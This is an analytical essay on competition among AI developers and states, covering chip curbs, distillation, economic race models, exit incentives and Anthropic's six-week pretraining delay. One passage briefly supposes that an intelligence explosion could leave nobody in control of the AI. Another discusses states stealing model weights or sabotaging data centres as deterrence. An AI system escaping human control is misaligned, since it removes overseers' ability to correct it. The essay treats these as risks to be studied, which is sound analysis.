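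The US government has now restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips as well. Chinese developers had been using foreign data centres to run Nvidia chips that they could not import. A US rule of 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

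Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If it released a model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model would on average be six months old instead of three. That would put it another three and a half points behind on the ECI, before counting any slowdown in its research. But the rule requires licences rather than banning all access, and it is too recent to have measurably affected new models.

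Differences among the American developers are smaller. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI. A rival three months behind on the same path would have about 30% less to spend at any time, which is a significant handicap but one that a better method could offset.

### If developers automate research internally

No developer has yet automated all of its research, so what would happen to these channels is a matter of inference.

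Distillation would probably weaken most, because it depends on access to the leader's best models. A leader that used those models mainly for its own research might release them late, in a weaker form or not at all. If it released nothing new for a year, followers could copy only what it had a year earlier. But the leader would lose the income from selling access to the models it withheld, which might limit how long it could withhold them.

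Published ideas would also help followers less if AI systems made most of the discoveries and developers kept them secret. But a follower that had automated its own research could make some of the same discoveries independently, and it might save time just by learning that something was possible.

Hiring rivals' staff would probably remain useful for longer. A researcher who leaves can take the most important idea with them, however many AI systems worked on it. But a small team supervising thousands of automated experiments may understand fewer of the details, so each person who left would take less practical knowledge.

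Followers can keep using the open-weight models they have already downloaded whatever the leader does, so any developer can start from at least the level of those models. How quickly that level rises depends on whether developers such as Moonshot can still afford to train strong models and are willing to give them away.

If AI research were automated, computing power would matter more. A developer with fewer chips can already run fewer experiments, and it would then also have fewer automated researchers. Chip controls would limit both, and followers that now make up for a lack of chips by copying would find it harder to do so.

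Rivals could still see many of the data centres, but less of what happened inside them. If research ran at twice today's speed, a developer that learned of a rival's progress three months late could miss what would now be six months of work. Followers would know less about how far they had to go, and leaders would have less warning that a follower was about to catch up. In the 1983 step race, a longer information lag keeps close followers in the contest, so secrecy would make epsilon-preemption less likely, though it would also make the leader harder to copy.

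## Whether followers in AI have reason to quit

Even a follower that could catch up may have no reason to try. In Proposition 1 of the 1983 paper, the follower quits because there is only one prize, the race ends when a firm wins it, and both firms would lose money if both stayed in. AI development only partly meets these conditions, and whether a follower has reason to quit differs between companies and states.

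### Where the race would end

A patent race has a finish line because the law stops the loser from using the invention, but no law would stop a second developer from building the same kind of AI as the first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. The only plausible goal it finds in AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough for complete world domination.

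Another candidate is the full automation of AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They expect a developer to reach this point in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. A rival three months behind on the same path would get there three months later, so reaching it first ends the race only if the leader can use those three months to shut its rivals out.

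If the leader needs six months to shut rivals out, a lead of one day, or even three months, does not secure the prize. For epsilon-preemption to apply, the leader would have to shut them out almost instantly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough to dominate rivals. If we number successive levels of capability, a developer at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. The contest would then resemble a tug-of-war. A follower that stays close can prevent the leader from winning without taking the lead, so it has a reason to continue even when it has little chance of coming first.

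Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give several reasons why a large gap would be hard to open. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, and followers can copy the leader. States can steal models, since most observers place AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five would stop the best-equipped states. States could also sabotage a leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion might still open a large gap quickly. They reply that it would also make it more likely that nobody stays in control of the AI. This risk makes winning less attractive, but it does not show that the gap would stay small.

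### What second place is worth

The alternative view is that the loser of the race also benefits. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that want to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most economically and militarily relevant thinking in place of people. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to safety. The first to succeed gets A, and the other gets a smaller but positive amount, B, because it can adopt the technology later.

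If either country accelerates, both bear a cost, c, for the extra danger. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from one half to x. Accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off at the baseline pace. When c is larger, they face a coordination problem instead, where each stays at the baseline pace if it expects the other to.

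For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, accelerating is worth 0.2 × 60, or 12. Both countries therefore race if c is 5 but can stay at the baseline pace if c is 20. If second place were worth 80, accelerating would be worth only 4, and they could avoid racing even if c were 5.

Neither country can leave this race, and neither starts behind, so the model can't show whether a follower would quit. But it does show that the difference between first and second place is what matters. The table adds a second prize to the earlier example with four years of preparation, in which each firm spends 50 on average if both stay. It gives the approximate prospects of a firm that starts a day late against a leader that stays.

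| Winner gets | Loser gets | If the follower stays | If it quits | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Nothing | 10 | 0 | Stay |
| 120 | 40, even if it has quit | 30 | 40 | Quit |
| 120 | 40, but only if it finishes too | 20 | 0 | Stay |
| 80 | Nothing | −10 | 0 | Quit |
| 80 | A loss of 40, even if it has quit | −30 | −40 | Stay |

A consolation prize can therefore restore epsilon-preemption. If the follower gets 40 without doing any work, staying in the race can gain it only the difference of 80, which is not enough to support two firms. If it must finish its own system to collect the 40, it stays. (In that row, a follower that loses has already prepared, so it expects to spend another 20 to earn the 40.)

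Abraham and colleagues' B is mostly of the free kind, because a country can use AI that another country has built. An AI company more often has to build its own model to benefit, because it can't sell access to one it hasn't developed. The prospect of second place may therefore encourage some countries to stop racing but companies to continue.

Income earned during the race can also give a follower reason to stay in. In another version of the RAND model, each round ends without AGI with probability p, and the countries earn a return of v per round from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. This adds v · p/(1 − p) to their expected payoff. If p is 0.9 and v is 2, the addition is 18, which could easily turn an expected loss into a profit. Developers that sell each generation of models are in a similar position. Konrad and Kovenock found that even small rewards along the way keep a follower competing.

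### Companies that left, entered or spent more

Some companies have stopped trying to build leading models. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and the company turned to business customers. Five months later, Google hired the founders of Character.AI, which then gave up building large models of its own.

These exits are poor evidence of epsilon-preemption. Both companies had much less money and computing power than the leaders, so they were more than slightly behind. Many of their researchers also stayed in the race, at larger companies. The exits fit ordinary follower discouragement better, because small firms could no longer meet the running costs.

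Other companies entered late. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, more than seven years after OpenAI was founded, and its Grok 4 model nearly matched OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Under the conditions of Proposition 1, a firm that far behind would not have started.

Large companies have also responded to falling behind by spending more. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had taken the lead with the public, and topped the Epoch Capabilities Index two years later. Meta, whose models were well behind the frontier, invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI in June 2025 and hired its chief executive to lead a new AI group. These responses look more like action-reaction than follower discouragement.

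Google and Meta may have had a special reason to persist. Both earn most of their money from advertising, which a rival's AI could threaten. That would put them in the last row of the table, where even a firm that has quit is worse off when a rival wins. Unlike Inflection, they can also pay for years of research out of other profits.

None of this shows whether the AI market has room for several developers in the long run, because a developer that loses money today can still expect to profit later, and one that makes money today may face a much more expensive next stage. If revenue did not keep up with the rapid growth in spending on computing power, some companies that can afford today's models might be unable to afford those of 2028 and have to leave. Long contracts for computing power could delay this, because a developer that must pay for the chips anyway saves little by quitting.

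### States that want to deny a rival the prize

A state that gives up the race ends up worse off than when it started if its rival can then dominate it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe this as a security dilemma, in which each state's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may disagree about which is ahead. If the follower believes it is level with its rival, it will not quit.

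Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table of payoffs to examine the case for racing. In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, two states get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage may be out of reach. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With these payoffs, though, racing is never worse than holding back. Against a state that does not race, both choices give 3, and against one that does, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. Their case therefore depends on the claims that a state's own racing makes its rival more likely to race, and that cooperation and deterrence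 can change the rival's choice. They also acknowledge that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would change the payoffs again.

The first of these claims is plausible at present. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because the assumptions that make winning attractive also make the race extremely dangerous.

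A state that can't win may still try to stop its rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, describes a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but both choose sabotage when they play only one round. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, which would use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Each state would refrain from building superintelligence because the others would sabotage the attempt. The result would resemble Harris and Vickers's blocking race, in which nobody makes the invention because the challenger expects the incumbent to respond.

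Such a standstill might not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that as algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without large data centres, so there will be fewer obvious targets. If data centres became secure against hackers and saboteurs, a military strike would be the only remaining threat. The deterrent also works only if every state understands it.

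### Rivals that choose when to stop

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* studies how far two rivals will push a dangerous technology before they stop, whereas preemption concerns which rival leaves. The firms start level and advance at the same fixed speed, so neither is behind while both are working. Each chooses when to stop permanently. A firm that has stopped keeps earning money from the technology it already has, but it earns less as its rival advances.

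While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, λ(t), depends only on the level of the more advanced firm and never falls as that level rises. Once both firms have stopped, a disaster can no longer happen. Each firm may therefore want to stop if the other does, but to continue otherwise.

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. They show that the more advanced firm always ends up between two limits. Write g(t, s) for the rate at which a firm's profit would grow if it went a little beyond level t while its rival stayed at s. The lower limit is the first level at which

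g(t, 0) ≤ λ(t),

and the upper limit is the first level at which

g(t, t) ≤ λ(t).

A firm would stop at the lower limit if its rival had never developed the technology, and at the upper limit if it thought its rival was about to freeze at the same level.

The argument for the upper limit uses backward induction. If one firm has stopped at that level or earlier, the other no longer gains enough from further progress to justify the risk, so it stops too. If both are still working when they reach the limit, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop at once. Stopping together is better than continuing, even on the optimistic assumption that the rival stands still, so neither goes further.

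The firms either stop at different levels below the upper limit or stop together on reaching it. If both planned to stop at the same moment below the limit, either could gain by going on a little longer than the other.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the value of the market grows with a firm's own technology at a rate of 0.3 a year, and the disaster hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4. γ measures how strongly customers prefer the better product. The percentages below are the chance of disaster before the more advanced firm stops.

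| Customers' preference for the better product | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 0) | 1.0 years (22%) | 1.0 years (22%) |
| Moderate (γ = 1) | 1.9 years (44%) | 3.5 years (78%) |
| Strong (γ = 2) | 1.6 years (36%) | 4.7 years (94%) |

The parameters are illustrative, so the percentages are not estimates for AI, but they do show that perfect observation can make rivals stop without making the outcome safe. The upper limit rises with γ because the firms care more about being ahead. The lower limit eventually falls again because a firm whose rival is far behind already has nearly all the customers.

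The result also depends on the danger ending when both firms stop. If the technology leaves a background risk that remains after they stop, their decision to stop depends on how fast that risk is growing. Raising the risk by the same amount at every level would then prolong the race, since firms would have less future profit to protect. Fudenberg and Koh add that the upper limit would no longer apply if firms could restart after stopping.

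### Late news and distrust

If a firm learns only later that its rival has stopped, it keeps advancing in the meantime. This makes stopping first less attractive, because the firm that stops loses profits while the danger continues. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this delay is random. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

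The critical lag can be very long. In one example, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 a year with its own progress and shrinks at 0.25 with its rival's, the discount rate is 0.1, and the disaster hazard is a constant 1 a year. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if the average lag exceeds 15 years. If the hazard were just above 0.5, the critical lag would be about five years. AI developers usually learn of each other's releases within months, so on these numbers this delay alone would not keep them racing. But it could take them longer to find out whether a rival that claimed to have stopped was still working in secret.

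With shorter lags, both firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they may wait beyond the upper limit. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under certain conditions on profits and risk, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. The table shows what happens in the same example, with a hazard of 1 a year, if each firm thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other is rational.

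| Average detection lag | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 2 years | They may stop at once or race forever |
| 15 months | They always race forever |
| 3 months | They race forever with a probability of at most 37% |

Shortening the lag before a firm learns that its rival has stopped makes it harder, and then easier, to get both firms to stop. When the lag is two years, waiting for proof that the rival has stopped is dangerous, so a firm may prefer to stop at an agreed moment without proof. At 15 months, waiting is safe enough to tempt each firm, and the agreement collapses. At three months, a firm can benefit from stopping first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

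This example requires little trust. If each firm believes there is a 50% chance that its rival is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is below 5% with a two-year lag and below 1% with a three-month lag. But a hazard of 1 a year makes disaster so likely that almost any chance of a joint stop is worth taking.

Leaders of AI companies describe a similar problem. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor also paused. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support work on ways for all frontier developers to slow down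 together.

### What a rival's exit would do for caution

If a slight lead did make the rival quit, the leader would have more time for safety. In several of the earlier models, close rivals hurry, and a leader can slow down once its rival has quit. But the leader in these models slows down to save money, and it need not spend the extra time on safety.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models safety directly. Each team gives up some safety for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. According to Abraham and colleagues, the model examines the effects of the teams' capability, enmity and uncertainty, but not their incentives to invest. Fudenberg and Koh point out that it is static, so teams cannot respond to one another during the race.

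A version with two teams that know each other's capability shows why near-ties are dangerous. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the higher capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level, s, is the probability of avoiding disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity.

Suppose the leader's capability is higher by d. The follower can win by choosing a safety level just over d below the leader's, which gives it about s − d. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It will therefore accept defeat only if

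s ≤ d/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so disaster follows in 80% of cases. A lead of 0.4 reduces the risk to 20%, and a lead of 0.5 removes it. If the rival had quit, the leader could be completely safe with no lead.

*Racing to Ruin* gives a similar answer for a rival that never starts. The remaining firm stops at the lower limit, which is 1.9 years instead of a possible 3.5 in the example with moderate preferences. But the chance of disaster is still 44%, because the firm wants the profits from further progress even without a competitor. Fudenberg and Koh also suspect that an exit could backfire if the danger grew with the number of advanced firms, because the remaining firm would face less risk and might continue for longer.

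Knowing more about a rival has different effects in the two models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a close rival can see exactly how much safety it must give up to win. In *Racing to Ruin*, the useful information is whether the rival has stopped.

A follower's exit would also concentrate power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse of AGI by whoever controls it as a catastrophic risk, and a leader without rivals would be in the best position to misuse it.

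### Anthropic's delay

A leading developer recently slowed down although no rival had quit. On 30 November 2026, when Anthropic had the top model on both main indexes, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

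Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about two fifths of a typical 15-week lead. If the next model came out six weeks late and rivals kept to their schedules, that lead would shrink to about two months.

The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for the delay and for a waiting period before a new model may help with AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

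| Measure | Estimated median effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

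Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the later run can use what the company learns in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would continue working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate.

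The delay therefore shows that competition does not force a leader to begin every training run as early as possible, but it is not a stop in Fudenberg and Koh's sense. Investors did not seem to see it as giving up the race either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly since the essay also contained other news.

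A leader that wants to stay ahead can delay only for about as long as its lead. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and an international agreement. If China refused and raced anyway, he thinks the United States should develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down too.
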